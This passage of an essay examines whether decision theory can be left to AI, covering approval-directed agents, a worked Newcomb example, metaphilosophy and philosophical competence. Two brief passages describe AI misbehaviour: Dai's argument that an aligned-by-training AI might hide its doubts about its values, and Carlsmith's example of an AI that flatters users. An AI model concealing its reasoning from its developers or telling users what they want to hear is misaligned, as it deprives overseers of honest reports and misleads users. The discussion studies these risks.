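Christiano explains the broader idea in *Approval directed agents*. An agent called Arthur always takes the action that his overseer, Hugh, would rate most highly if he considered it at length. Arthur can replace his decision procedure whenever Hugh would approve of the change. A CDT agent, by contrast, replaces its decision procedure only with whatever CDT recommends, and so becomes a Son-of-CDT agent.

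The imagined Hugh could start with a few hours to think about each action, and people could give him more time and better tools as Arthur became more capable. This partly answers Dai's objection to black-box designs, because an AI does not need superhuman power to predict what someone would say after a few hours of thought. But a few hours would not be enough to settle decision theory, so early versions of Arthur would have to rely on Hugh's existing opinions about it.

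### What the proposal leaves inside the AI

Christiano concedes a difficulty about the internal structure of AI systems. A superintelligent AI is unlikely to list its possible actions and score each in turn, and it also has to decide what to think about and how. *Indirect decision theory* acknowledges that "maximise E[*U*(*w*)]" might be a very useful principle for organising all of this, and that "maximise E[*U*′(*a*)]" might not be a satisfactory replacement.

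The designer of a goal-directed chess program can judge every part by whether it helps to win games. In an approval-directed program, Hugh would instead have to rate steps such as which line of play to examine next. Christiano thinks Hugh could do this, at least in imagination, and that an AI could also make its internal decisions by approval. But he says that probably the most important open question is whether anyone can realistically build an intelligent system this way without introducing goals inside it. If nobody can, the parts that have goals will need some method of choosing how to pursue them, and Hugh may never have approved of that method.

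Christiano considers this the best reason to study decision theory today, though a weaker one than people often assume. He has also favored learning in AI design generally. In an exchange with Yudkowsky, he argued that programmers who hand-code solutions have a worse record than those who let systems learn, and that even probabilistic reasoning now seems like something a system should learn for itself. Yudkowsky mainly worried that they might not find out which of them was right until a mistake would be disastrous.

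### A worked example

Christiano gives no numerical example, but Newcomb's problem can supply one, with credences chosen purely for illustration. Suppose an AI is 70% confident that idealised reflection would lead us to endorse EDT and 30% confident that it would lead us to endorse CDT. Suppose also that we would rate each option by its expected winnings under the theory we endorsed, and that the CDT calculation gives the opaque box a 50% chance of being full.

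| Theory endorsed on reflection | AI's credence | Rating of one box | Rating of both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | 70% | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| CDT | 30% | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| Expected rating | | $843,000 | $158,000 |

The bottom row comes from weighting each rating by the AI's credence:

- One box: 0.7 × $990,000 + 0.3 × $500,000 = $843,000
- Both boxes: 0.7 × $11,000 + 0.3 × $501,000 = $158,000

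The AI takes one box without having settled which theory is correct.

However, averaging across theories is itself a decision rule, and people can reasonably dispute it. If the credences are swapped, so that the AI is 70% confident in CDT, one box gets an expected rating of $647,000 and both boxes get $354,000. The AI still takes one box, even though taking both rates higher under the theory it considers more likely. One box rates $979,000 higher under EDT, while both boxes rate only $1,000 higher under CDT, so the AI will take one box unless its credence in EDT falls below about 0.1%.

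Someone who thinks an agent should simply follow the most probable theory would take both boxes in the second case. A causal decision theorist might also object to putting the two sets of ratings on one scale. She thinks most of the $979,000 measures how good the news would be, and she sees no reason to trade that against money her choice would bring her.

Even the scale Hugh uses for his ratings can change what the AI does. In an example from *Approval directed agents*, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing but believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh always rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, Arthur drives across, because crossing is 99% likely to be best. He could decide not to cross if the ratings reflected how bad a collapse would be. In Newcomb's problem, the same 0-or-1 scale would make the AI follow whichever decision theory it considered more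 probable, while ratings in dollars would make it average across the theories.

What Hugh knows when he rates an action also matters. If he looks inside the opaque box and rates each option by the money it yields, taking both boxes scores $1,000 more than taking one, whatever he finds. But Arthur has not seen inside, so he has to estimate the ratings, and EDT and CDT still disagree about how to calculate that estimate, E[*U*′(*a*)]. If he treats his own choice as evidence about the box, as EDT does, he expects $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. If he holds the contents fixed, as CDT does, he expects taking both to score $1,000 more.

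Hugh can avoid this by rating actions according to what Arthur knew at the time, as Christiano recommends for a different reason in the bridge case. So the proposal can work here, but only if the builders specify the ratings carefully and notice that these apparently technical details affect how the AI decides.

An AI of this kind could replace its averaging rule if it expected Hugh to approve. Until then, it would use averaging to decide whether to replace the rule. This is a milder version of the CDT agent's problem, because Hugh's eventual judgement does not have to follow the rule that Arthur starts with.

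### Whether a method is easier to get right than an answer

Dai's factoring example suggests that finding a good method for philosophy may be easier for builders than finding the correct decision theory directly. A commenter objected in 2019 that the first task includes the second, because builders who could ensure that an AI would find and fix every flaw in its decision theory would already have solved decision theory.

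A method for finding the correct decision theory is already a solution to decision theory in a narrow sense. If a program will eventually print the correct theory, then "do whatever the printed theory recommends" is a correct decision rule. But nobody can use that rule to choose between one box and two in Newcomb's problem until the program finishes, just as knowing how to factor numbers does not tell anyone the factors of a particular number. Dai accepted that a solution at the level of method would also solve decision theory, and said only that it seemed easier to reach.

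The objection still has some force. The builders should trust the resulting theory no more than they trust the method, unless they can check the theory in some other way. The AI will also need a way to act before the method produces a result.

The commenter then asked how anyone could trust an AI to remove its own flaws without being able to verify that it had none. Dai replied that nobody has a reliable definition of a flaw, but he recognised that this might seem to count against metaphilosophy too.

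People can identify some flaws in decision-making without a complete decision theory. Jesse Clifton and a co-author note that we can all agree it is bad to take a sequence of actions that we are certain is worse for us than some alternative. For example, someone might pay a dollar to exchange an apple for a banana, another to exchange the banana for a cherry, and a third to exchange the cherry for the original apple. She would end up with the same apple and three dollars less. Builders could test an AI for this kind of mistake.

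But Clifton and a co-author argue that pragmatic principles like this provide little guidance about what to do. In Newcomb's problem, for example, one-boxers and two-boxers can both accept the principle and still disagree about whether taking one box violates it.

The commenter also suggested a more modest target. An AI named Alice might start with an exploitable decision theory but be certain to repair it within a hundred years. She would be safe if nobody exploited her before then. Her builders would have to show only that she would repair her flaws before anyone exploited them, not that she had none at the start.

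Dai's argument for expecting an AI to improve relies on the idea of a basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which a process reaches the same end. A marble released anywhere inside a bowl rolls to the bottom, but one released just outside the rim rolls away. Dai guessed that correct metaphilosophy might have a larger basin than correct decision theory. If so, an AI could start with a somewhat mistaken way of doing philosophy and use it to examine and gradually correct that same method, without its builders having to find every mistake.

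He cited people as evidence. He thought that the decision theory people actually use is clearly outside the basin of the correct one, but that their metaphilosophy is plausibly inside the right basin. If a logical decision theory is correct, the CDT agent who rewrites herself is outside its basin, but a person who can be argued out of CDT may still be able to reach it.

The evidence is thin, though. People's ability to change their minds does not show that they change them for the better. Philosophers have discussed Newcomb's problem for more than fifty years without reaching agreement, although that may be too little time for a small field to resolve a hard problem.

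A philosophical method can also lead its user to dismiss the objections that would correct it. A philosopher who judges theories only by their simplicity would give no weight to intuitions about particular cases, such as Nozick's example of the man who chooses baseball to avoid evidence of a disease. She would also ignore any intuition that her method was too austere, so she would be as stuck as the CDT agent. Dai's guess may be correct, but nobody has measured either basin, and even a large basin wouldn't help an AI that starts outside it.

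Any decision theory that people devise may have flaws that other agents can exploit. He therefore thought it seemed bad to put a superhuman amount of computation into anything except philosophy until that work gave reason to do something else. An AI company would have trouble following this advice, because its customers want the computation for other things.

Dai still saw several uses for human research on decision theory. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) classifies his case as "incidental utility", meaning that he claims the research has some value for AI safety, but not that it is essential or more important than other work. The paper cites his hope that it will help people understand how AI systems with flawed decision procedures might fail. He also hoped to learn whether people can make real progress in decision theory and, if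 so, what kind of thinking produces it. This would help anyone attempting white-box AI, who would need examples of successful philosophy to analyse.

### When the guide's concepts run out

Christiano's proposal relies on human judgement, though idealised. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer asks whether human concepts could guide an AI as far beyond us as we are beyond ants. Nobody can give an example of an option that humans cannot conceive of, so Conitzer reverses the roles. He writes seven short memoirs by imaginary humans who serve ants according to the ants' own concepts.

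In the first memoir, the humans spear anteaters and build bridges for the ants. They never study infectious disease, so they don't know what to do when an epidemic strikes. In the second, they enjoy killing anteaters so much that they farm them and release them beside the colonies. In the fifth, they understand the fungus that is killing the ants but may take only actions that an ant could recognise. They can lead an infected ant away from its colony but cannot develop an antifungal, and many colonies collapse.

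The seventh memoir comes closest to Christiano's proposal. A "Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences" tries to work out what ants would want if they understood everything that humans understand. It decides, after some controversy, that some ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light to watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer is not sure that such questions have answers, because an ant would have to become a different kind of creature to understand them. If the Council instead maximised the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be following its own view of what is good for ants.

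The same could happen with *U*′(*a*). If an AI considers an action that depends on ideas no human can grasp, we could judge the action only after reflection had changed us a great deal, and different changes might lead to different judgements. Christiano noticed the related problem that a person who reflected for a very long time might come to care less about the real world. He expected a few hours of thought to be much safer, but someone who thinks for only a few hours keeps roughly the concepts they began with, which Conitzer fears are too limited.

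This problem may be less serious for decision theory than for ethics. Conitzer observes that people might feel more comfortable leaving moral questions to a superintelligent AI if there are moral facts. The same reasoning applies to facts about rational choice. If they exist, an AI might discover them without relying on our concepts, as the Council could learn physics without consulting ants. Dai seems to have something like this in mind when he writes of "correct" decision theory. If there are no such facts, the AI can rely only on our judgement or its own.

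The analogy with ants also assumes a very large gap in intelligence. People can already state Newcomb's problem and follow the arguments on each side, so their present difficulty with decision theory is not a lack of basic concepts. Conitzer assumes that people's brains will stay roughly as they are, which excludes the enhancement of human intelligence that Dai preferred in 2013. He accepts that many researchers may be thinking of less extreme AI, whose reasoning people could follow with enough effort, but he warns that such an AI would probably know as little as we do about how things look to a superintelligence.

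Conitzer suggests that aligning a true superintelligence may be "philosophy-complete", meaning that doing it really well would require solving every problem in philosophy, including decision theory. He borrows "complete" from computer science, where a problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and a solution to it would provide solutions to all the others. Computer scientists often find methods that work reasonably well on complete problems they cannot solve efficiently in general. Conitzer hopes that people can do something similar for alignment, perhaps over a long period of reflection or with help from AI that is advanced but not yet superhuman.

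## What philosophical competence means, and whether the goal is too vague

Leaving decision theory to an AI makes sense only if the AI is good at philosophy, but people who discuss the plan disagree about what that means. Some critics think the goal is too vague to guide anyone.

### Questions without an established method

In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Dai describes philosophy as what people do when they try to answer questions without an established method for doing so. Factoring a number doesn't require philosophy, because there are known methods for it. Newcomb's problem is philosophical because people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about how to decide what to choose.

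Dai connects this with distributional shift, in which a system faces cases unlike those it learned from. People sometimes notice that a situation is unfamiliar, feel confused and stop to think, whereas the machine-learning systems he had in mind in 2019 would keep applying what they had learned. So one part of competence is noticing when a familiar method no longer applies.

A commenter thought that this kind of confusion might be ordinary. Someone who has seen a coin land heads 1,000 times will be nearly certain that it always does. A single tail makes her much less sure, and her confusion prompts her to learn more before she bets again. She already knows that she can learn more by tossing the coin again, whereas a person puzzled by Newcomb's problem also has to work out what would help.

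Dai suspects that philosophy can solve problems of any kind, but only very slowly. It has therefore been most useful for finding faster methods. For example, people stopped settling each question about nature by philosophical argument once they worked out how to do science. Decision theory is an attempt to do something similar for choices, and metaphilosophy would be an attempt to do it for philosophy itself. Dai therefore counts skill at improving one's own way of doing philosophy as part of competence.

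Others accept roughly the same boundary but doubt that the subjects inside it have much in common. One participant in the discussion of Dai's *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023) suggested that philosophy is whatever lacks agreed criteria of success at a given time. If so, there may be no single skill of doing philosophy well.

### A machine that may always revise its output

Dai compares philosophy to an unusual kind of computer. A Turing machine is an idealised computer whose answer normally counts only once it stops. The AI pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber described a "general" Turing machine that can change what it has already written. This machine solves a problem if it makes a finite number of changes and its last answer is correct, even if it never stops running.

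No ordinary machine can determine for every program whether it will ever finish, but a general one can. It writes "no", starts running the program, and changes the answer to "yes" if the program finishes. It changes its answer at most once, and its final answer is always right. But while the answer is "no", a reader cannot tell from it whether the program will finish later, however long the machine has been running.

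Dai thinks philosophers are in a similar position, because a new argument can always change their minds. In mathematics a proof usually ends the debate, perhaps after a round or two of finding and fixing mistakes, but in philosophy there may be no fixed number of rounds that is enough. So even if every philosopher agreed about Newcomb's problem, they could not be sure that a later argument wouldn't change their minds.

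Someone who depended on such a machine would want to understand and copy it, or protect it if she could not. Dai draws the same lesson for human philosophy. Protecting it might mean halting technological progress or giving simulated people a safe place to think. He is wary of training an AI to imitate philosophers' visible behaviour, because the imitation might eventually settle on different answers without anyone knowing.

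The comparison explains how an answer could be correct without anyone being able to confirm it, but it does not show that philosophers will reach a correct answer. A machine that switches forever between "one box" and "both boxes" does not solve Newcomb's problem, and neither does one that settles on the wrong answer. Dai says only that we seem to have no reason to think there are kinds of problems philosophy cannot solve.

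### Proposing, evaluating and changing one's standards

To explain why imitation is difficult, Dai divides philosophical reasoning into three activities:

- proposing new ideas, arguments and counterarguments
- evaluating the existing ones
- updating a hidden state, in response to past arguments, that changes how one does the other two

A philosopher who reads Nozick's story about the man who picks baseball may judge it a good objection to EDT. Afterwards she may also look for hidden common causes more readily in other examples and trust correlations less. Her papers will contain her arguments and her verdicts on other people's, but probably not this change in her habits.

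Dai allows that it might work to train an AI only to evaluate arguments and then search for the arguments it scores most highly, but he sees no reason to be confident that it would. The AI would keep the standards that philosophers had when it was trained, and the search might find arguments that score highly only because they exploit its mistakes. If his model is right, a competent philosopher has to judge arguments well, think of considerations that nobody has raised, and revise her standards without making them worse.

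One critic pointed out that the same model describes a chess player, who thinks of moves, evaluates them and learns from experience. This is true, because the model describes thinking in general. But a chess player with bad standards will lose games and can find out that something is wrong, while philosophical thinking differs from other thinking because it has no such check.

### Philosophy that people would endorse on reflection

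Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic, also starts from unfamiliar cases in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (January 2026). He says that philosophers often take a concept people apply easily in ordinary life and work out how it applies elsewhere. For example, they proposed that knowledge is justified true belief, then considered cases such as a woman who reads the correct time from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Her belief is true and she has good reason for it, but most of us would not say that she knows the time. Philosophers typically keep revising their principles and their judgements about cases until the two fit together, a result they call "reflective equilibrium".

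Unlike Dai, Carlsmith doubts that there is always a correct way to do this. His example is the question of whether it is wrong to use pigs in medical experiments. People could extend their existing moral concepts to this question in several ways, and perhaps none of them is objectively right. We might still care which way an AI chooses, because one of them is "ours". So Carlsmith aims for philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection, which he calls "human-like". An AI could reason much better than any human philosopher and still be human-like in this sense.

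Carlsmith divides philosophical competence into capability and disposition. An AI has the capability if it can do this kind of philosophy well, and the disposition if it does so when it matters. An AI that could write an excellent essay on Newcomb's problem, but always told users whatever they seemed to want to hear, would have the capability without the disposition. He expects sufficiently advanced AI to acquire the capability eventually, so he worries more about the disposition.

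Carlsmith's definition and Dai's would apply to different AIs if people would endorse a mistaken theory even after long reflection. Suppose that CDT is correct but everyone would end up accepting LDT. An AI that reasoned its way to CDT would have found the truth, but not by a kind of philosophy that people would endorse. Carlsmith leaves open whether this can happen.

"Endorse on reflection" also leaves much undecided. One of his readers warned against making reflective equilibrium part of the definition, since some philosophers reject it. Dai objected that people disagree so much that much human philosophy must be wrong, even within a single tradition. An AI's builders would apparently have to impose their own tradition on everyone or have the AI reproduce all traditions, perhaps with some compromise between them. He finds none of these options attractive.

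Carlsmith anticipates part of this objection. He says that asking whose philosophy an AI should do is like asking whose values it should serve, and that much of the technical problem is the same whatever the answer. That seems right, but someone still has to choose, and the choice may determine which decision theory the AI ends up with.

### Intelligence, knowledge and correct opinions

Philosophical competence differs from general intelligence. The CDT agent who rewrites herself may be brilliant at predicting the consequences of each design but never question whether that kind of consequence is what matters.

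In the comments on *My take on agent foundations* (2018), Dai distinguished general rationality from philosophical competence, the ability to reason well about philosophical questions. He also distinguished philosophical competence from metaphilosophical competence, the ability to work out how to do philosophy or how to teach it to an AI, since someone might discover a good algorithm for philosophy but be too slow to carry it out. Motivation is separate from these abilities. Dai imagined a robot whose philosophy module was connected only to a loudspeaker, so that it could explain what rationality requires while its body went on doing something foolish.

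The post's author thought that enough of any one of these abilities would bring the others with it. On this view, philosophy is like science with very little data, where the data are intuitions about what concepts should mean and philosophical theories are hypotheses to fit them. A sufficiently rational AI would therefore not get confused by philosophy as people do. Dai replied that people have different intuitions, and that having good ones seems to be an important part of competence that rationality does not obviously supply. Newcomb's problem illustrates his point, because the two camps disagree about which intuitions the right theory should fit.

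Knowing the literature is not enough either. The decision theorists in the 2020 survey presumably knew the arguments about Newcomb's problem better than anyone, but they still disagreed. If the problem has a correct answer, some of them got it wrong. Knowledge of past debates is also of limited use when a case is new.

Holding the right view does not make someone competent either. If LDT is correct, a program that printed "one box" in response to every question would be right about Newcomb's problem, even though its answer doesn't depend on what it was asked.

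### Whether competence is separable from alignment

In 2018, a contributor to the forum LessWrong argued that competence and alignment cannot be separated. The contributor imagined a button that makes any one person a million billion times more powerful, so that they think faster, become more intelligent and gain enough resources to overpower everyone else. The contributor tentatively guessed that fewer than 100 living people would have a better than even chance of avoiding an irreversible catastrophe.

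Some of these people might fall into an "epistemic pit", a mistaken conclusion that they might never escape, or only after an extremely long time. This danger is greater for someone with total power, who has much less reason to listen to critics. Others might do something irreversible before they understood it, such as building an even more powerful AI. All of these people have human values, so the contributor concluded that human values are not enough for alignment.

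One objector thought the estimate was far too pessimistic. He argued that more than 1% of people would let the world go on debating much as it does now, so tens of millions of people would be safe to choose. Another pointed out that the button mixes up distrust of a person's judgement with the fear that he is selfish. The contributor replied that bad values often come from bad judgement. A man may be selfish because he believes everyone else is, and others may respond to his selfishness in ways that confirm his belief.

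The argument gives a good reason to think that a powerful AI needs competence as well as good aims, but it does not show that competence leads to good aims. The contributor said that an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips would also need philosophical competence before it could safely build a more powerful successor. That competence would make it better at making paperclips and more dangerous to us.

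Some people would define alignment to include philosophical competence. A commenter on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* argued that an AI told to "maximize ethical goodness" would be misaligned if it followed its own bad philosophy, because its user did not intend that. The commenter expected a capable AI to see the problem, work hard on its philosophy and keep its options open in the meantime. Another participant suspected that people could misuse such a broad definition to justify research that does nothing about philosophy.

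Dai has since argued that training meant to align an AI could make it worse at philosophy, or less honest about it. *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* (December 2025) considers an AI rewarded in training for having the values its developers want. The AI may come to treat those values as correct and suppress any reasoning that raises doubts about them. Or it might realise that it should be less certain about aligning with humans, and hide this.

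### Two rigorous reasoners who disagree

Suppose Maya takes one box in Newcomb's problem and Tom takes both. They are equally intelligent, have read the same papers, and want the same things, and each can state the other's case in terms the other accepts. It is hard to say which of them is more competent.

Dai appears to think that it is Maya. He writes that humans do a lot of bad philosophy and often cannot recognise good philosophy, citing the popularity of two-boxing among professionals as an example. But a two-boxer could say the same about one-boxing. If we test competence with a disputed answer, the plan to delegate decision theory becomes circular, because we would select an AI for agreeing with us and then treat its agreement as evidence. Dai's comparison with the general Turing machine suggests a better view, which is that Maya and Tom may both be partway through a long process,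 and we can infer little from their present answers about where they will end up.

On Carlsmith's definition, the answer depends on whose reasoning we would endorse after reflection. We do not know that either, and different people might endorse different reasoners.

A commenter on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* suggested that the two camps may be answering slightly different questions. Tom may be asking which decision is most useful in this situation, while Maya asks what an agent with the most useful general decision procedure would do. If so, whoever notices this first might be the more competent of the two, but they would still have to settle which question to act on.

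Another commenter distinguished uncertainty about a question that has an answer from indecision between incompatible ways of reasoning. Further thought can resolve the uncertainty, but it may leave a person free to pick either way of reasoning. If Maya and Tom disagree because they picked different ways of reasoning, they may still disagree however skilled they are.

The concept of competence is still useful in easier comparisons. Suppose Lena also takes both boxes and accepts CDT. Someone points out that, by her own theory, she should make herself a one-boxer if she can do so before the predictor examines her. She rejects the argument but can't find a mistake in it. Maya and Tom can agree that Lena is reasoning badly, even though they disagree about which boxes to take.

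### Whether the concept covers all hard thinking

Connor Leahy, the head of an AI company, complained to Dai that metaphilosophy is "hopelessly broad". He thought anyone who works hard enough on any problem will reach it, and that a category containing everything is usually a sign of confusion. He also thought people reason badly over long chains of abstract argument unless they regularly test their ideas against reality. He expected building a company to teach him more about philosophy than thinking in isolation would.

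Dai asked which philosophical questions this would clarify and who had succeeded that way. Leahy answered mainly from his own experience. He said that acting in the world had made him far less confused about his values and practical decisions.

A different commenter described philosophy as applying habits from subjects that provide feedback to questions that provide none. One example comes from the "Dutch book", a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Someone who thinks rain and no rain are each 60% likely should be willing to pay 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it rains and another 60 cents for one that pays $1 if it does not. She would spend $1.20 and get back $1. Bookmakers learned to avoid this with real money at stake, and philosophers turned the lesson into an argument about rational belief. On this account, a competent philosopher knows how far to trust such habits, and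 her errors are likely to grow as she moves further from the cases that tested them. Dai doubted that this account explained his own work on decision theory, because he could not identify any tested habits detailed enough to have produced it.

Breadth alone is not a serious objection, since "unsolved problem" is also a very broad category and researchers find it useful. But breadth does make training and testing harder, because an AI might be good at finding counterexamples and bad at knowing when to abandon a theory. Dai himself allows that competence may be a "vector instead of a scalar", meaning that it might take several numbers to describe. Builders who want help with decision theory can reduce the difficulty by focusing on how well an AI reasons about that subject, not about all of philosophy.

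### Whether there is a correct way to do philosophy

Leahy also thought it plausible that nobody's way of doing philosophy is correct, just as nobody's preferences are. People may make things up, influenced by their starting assumptions and surroundings. He still thought some philosophical methods could be better than others, as with the algorithms that programmers use to train neural networks. No algorithm is best for every network, but some are better at solving the problems people care about.

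Dai has considered this possibility and wishes more people would study it. Another participant argued that it would make the subject more urgent, because a very capable AI might discover a correct method without our help, but if there is none, we would have to decide which ways of reasoning we endorse before we hand questions over to agents smarter than us. Another commenter suggested that decision theories might vary between powerful minds as freely as goals do, in which case an AI would not reason about choices as we would like unless someone made sure of it. This fits the earlier finding that CDT and EDT agents would rewrite themselves into different kinds of agent.

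So the goal would still be meaningful if there were no correct method. But we would have more reason to prefer Carlsmith's definition to one that refers to the truth, and Dai's question about whose tradition to use would be much harder to avoid.

### Whether the goal could justify any cost

A critic of Dai worried that people who try to solve every philosophical problem will never succeed, and might then use their failure to justify policies that require great sacrifices, such as a pause in AI development. Dai does favour a pause. In 2019 he gave a related reason for working on metaphilosophy, saying that someone has to attempt it to produce evidence that it is hard. Without such evidence, he did not know how to persuade people to accept sacrifices such as stopping technological progress.

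Carlsmith thinks discussions of alignment have often set the standard too high. He agrees that a good future probably depends on answering questions about consciousness, ethics and decision theory. But he denies that people need to answer them now, or even to know what answering them would involve. We have to take the next few steps well, he writes, but "we don't need to know the full path". People have always been in this position, and he does not think powerful AI changes it.

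Carlsmith adds that most philosophical mistakes are survivable. People get by despite disagreeing about whether a hot dog is a sandwich or whether a particular remark was dishonest. An AI does not need sophisticated philosophy to know that it should not kill everyone, and when it is unsure, it can often ask. Carlsmith is most concerned about mistakes that permanently send civilisation in the wrong direction. His main example is manipulation, since an AI that asks people what counts as manipulation may influence their answer by the way it asks. He also mentions decision theory, because an AI with a bad approach to it might cause a catastrophe in a conflict or negotiation.

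Dai replied that AI systems might overtake people in most fields while remaining bad at philosophy, and that by then it would probably be too late to stop. He later added that the AI systems might recognise their own weakness and see why it called for a pause, but he doubted that they would do so by default.

Dai's worry is a reason to take philosophical competence seriously, but it cannot justify every measure that might help achieve it. To decide whether a twenty-year pause is worthwhile, we would need some idea of how much progress philosophers would make in that time. Dai's own comparison with a general Turing machine implies that nobody can say when the right answer will appear. This makes a particular pause harder to justify on these grounds, though a pause may have other benefits. Having a few more people work on the problem is much easier to justify, and some of Dai's defenders ask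 only for that.

A participant on the Effective Altruism Forum proposed a more limited goal, in which an AI counts as philosophically competent if it would not cause an existential catastrophe through philosophical incompetence. This definition doesn't require the AI to be a perfect philosopher, but nobody could use it to check an AI in advance.

### Whether anyone could recognise success

An early commenter on *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* did not see how we could know that we had solved the problem. Dai answered that he wants to understand what people are doing, or should be doing, when they do philosophy. He hopes to understand this at least as well as we understand mathematics and science.

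Logicians can define a formal proof exactly. Each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, and a computer can check it. Our understanding of science is less complete. One model gives every hypothesis a starting probability, which is higher if a shorter program can generate its predictions, then updates these probabilities on the evidence. Dai thinks this model leaves out something important about how people learn from experience, so his standard does not require a finished theory. Even the definition of a proof is only a partial account of mathematics, because it does not cover which theorems are worth proving or how to find the proofs.

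The comparison with logic shows that success could take a recognisable form. But logicians could test their definition of proof against many proofs that mathematicians already accepted, while philosophers have fewer agreed examples. The stopped clock is one, since nearly everyone accepts that such cases refute the simple definition of knowledge. It is an example of a good objection, though, and philosophers agree much less often about what makes a good solution.

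Dai set a more demanding standard in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum. He thought that solving certain problems about values would require an account of the right way to reflect that was "so convincing that everyone ends up agreeing with it". Such an account would help settle whose philosophy an AI should use, but agreement is poor evidence of truth, because a very persuasive AI might convince everyone of a false theory. Some committed two-boxers might also never accept the true theory.

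The commenter who had asked about success suggested building better and better models of philosophical reasoning. We could become more confident if the models kept accepting one another's answers and also agreed with people reasoning under protected conditions. Dai replied that the models might all fail on some class of problems that nobody had thought to test.

### Attempts at a formal definition

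*My take on agent foundations* proposes that part of competence already has an exact definition, the logical induction criterion. The criterion treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. If the reasoner thinks a mathematical claim is 10% likely to be true, a trader can pay 10 cents for a ticket that will be worth $1 if it is. Suppose the reasoner gives this same low probability to each of an endless series of claims that are all later proved. A trader who spots the pattern can make 90 cents on every ticket, so the total profit has no limit. The criterion requires that no feasible trading strategy can make unlimited profit while risking only a limited amount, so the reasoner must eventually correct its prices. The post treats this as a definition of not being stuck in an epistemic pit forever.

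But "eventually" might mean after a billion years, and tickets on philosophical claims may never pay out. For example, nobody has proved or refuted the claim that it is rational to take both boxes. Dai thought that MIRI could solve every problem on its research agenda and still not know how to build a philosophically competent AI.

In *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, which won a prize in a competition about automating wisdom and philosophy, Thane Ruthenis tries to define philosophical reasoning. Ruthenis identifies its core as finding new "ontologies", small sets of concepts that let us describe a whole subject simply and predict it fairly well. For example, chemists once explained burning as the release of a substance called phlogiston. But some materials became lighter when they burned and metals became heavier, so phlogiston had to have positive mass in some cases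 and negative mass in others. Concepts such as atoms and molecules worked for all these materials.

Ruthenis borrows his mathematics from the alignment researcher John Wentworth. Let *L*₁, *L*₂ and so on be detailed facts about a subject, and let *H* be a higher-level description. *H* is a good description if, for each fact *L*ᵢ,

P(*L*ᵢ | *H* and all the other facts) ≈ P(*L*ᵢ | *H*).

In other words, once we know *H*, the other facts add almost nothing to what we know about *L*ᵢ. Consider a coin that is equally likely to be fair or to have heads on both sides. If the first toss lands heads, the chance of heads on the second rises from 75% to about 83%. But if we know which kind of coin it is, the first toss doesn't change the chance of heads on the second, so the kind of coin is a suitable *H*. Ruthenis suggests that philosophical reasoning means finding *H* when we have only the facts,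 while most other reasoning applies an *H* that we already have.

This definition is much more precise than "thinking hard", though it also covers parts of physics and business. Ruthenis accepts this and uses "philosophy", as the name of a discipline, only for attempts to divide up reality as a whole. He leaves open how to choose the starting facts and what mental process finds *H*. His definition does suggest that if experts favour different versions of *H*, probably none of those versions is right yet.

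The definition doesn't specify which variables an agent should treat as hers to choose, and that is a large part of what decision theorists disagree about. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's act and the predictor's guess are correlated, but if we know the output of her decision procedure, we learn almost nothing more about the guess from her act. So that output is a suitable *H*, and LDT recommends that she choose as if she were setting it. In Nozick's story, the gene is just as suitable an *H* for the man's career and his disease, but LDT does not recommend that he choose as if he were setting his genes.

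The objection that the goal is too vague is therefore hardest to answer when it concerns success. If an AI told us it had found the right decision theory, we would have no agreed standard for deciding whether it had. We can still limit the goal to decision theory, accept that there may be no objectively correct method, and limit what we would give up to achieve it. We can also recognise some bad reasoning, such as Lena's, without agreeing about Newcomb's problem.

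## Whether training will produce philosophical competence

Developers build today's leading AI systems by training a large neural network to predict text, then rewarding it for responses that people prefer or answers that a computer can confirm. Any philosophical skill the systems have comes from this training rather than from rules written by hand. Anyone who plans to leave decision theory to an AI is therefore relying on the training to produce good philosophy, perhaps without any special effort to teach it.

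### Competence as a by-product of intelligence

Carlsmith is confident that AI will be capable of good philosophy and worries more about whether it will be disposed to do it. He reasons that an AI better than people at everything is by definition better at philosophy, and that a superintelligent one would know how people would extend their concepts to an unfamiliar case.

This argument is close to a tautology, and it leaves open when the ability will arrive. Carlsmith accepts that the timing matters. People will want help from systems well short of superintelligence, and teaching philosophy to those systems may take special effort. If an AI can design its successors before it can reason well about how they should make decisions, the ability may arrive too late.

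Matthew Adelstein, a philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, gives a reason in *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026) to expect AI systems to develop philosophical ability even if nobody aims for it. He observes that evolution gave people intelligence and various intuitions because these helped them reproduce, not because they led to true beliefs about philosophical questions such as Newcomb's problem, yet people turned out to be able to do philosophy. AI developers want systems that think clearly about important subjects, which is much closer to philosophical competence than anything evolution selected for. Adelstein therefore expects AI systems to become better philosophers than people in the long run.

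He gives odds of about 60% that the world could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions. This is not his probability that ordinary training will be enough, and he does not say when such systems would be built. He "could see things going either way" on whether general superintelligence would bring great philosophical ability with it. He also thinks AI will probably get closer to the right moral answers than people do, even if it never reaches them.

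A participant on the Effective Altruism Forum defined competence as not causing an existential catastrophe through bad philosophy, and put the chance of it arising by default at 30% or 40%, assuming the AI does what its users intend. The two figures are estimates of different things, and neither is specifically about decision theory.

Adelstein's evolutionary argument depends on people already having philosophical knowledge. He gives persuasive examples of things people know but cannot directly verify, such as that the universe is billions of years old rather than five minutes old with every appearance of age. But these questions are much easier than Newcomb's problem. One-boxers and two-boxers have the same evolutionary history, so evolution has not equipped people well enough to agree on the questions an AI would need to settle.

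Some philosophers draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same history. According to an "evolutionary debunking argument," we should distrust our moral beliefs because evolution shaped them to help us reproduce, whether or not they were true. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, note that such arguments support drastic changes to human values. If the debunkers are right, an AI that learns its intuitions from human writing may learn unreliable ones.

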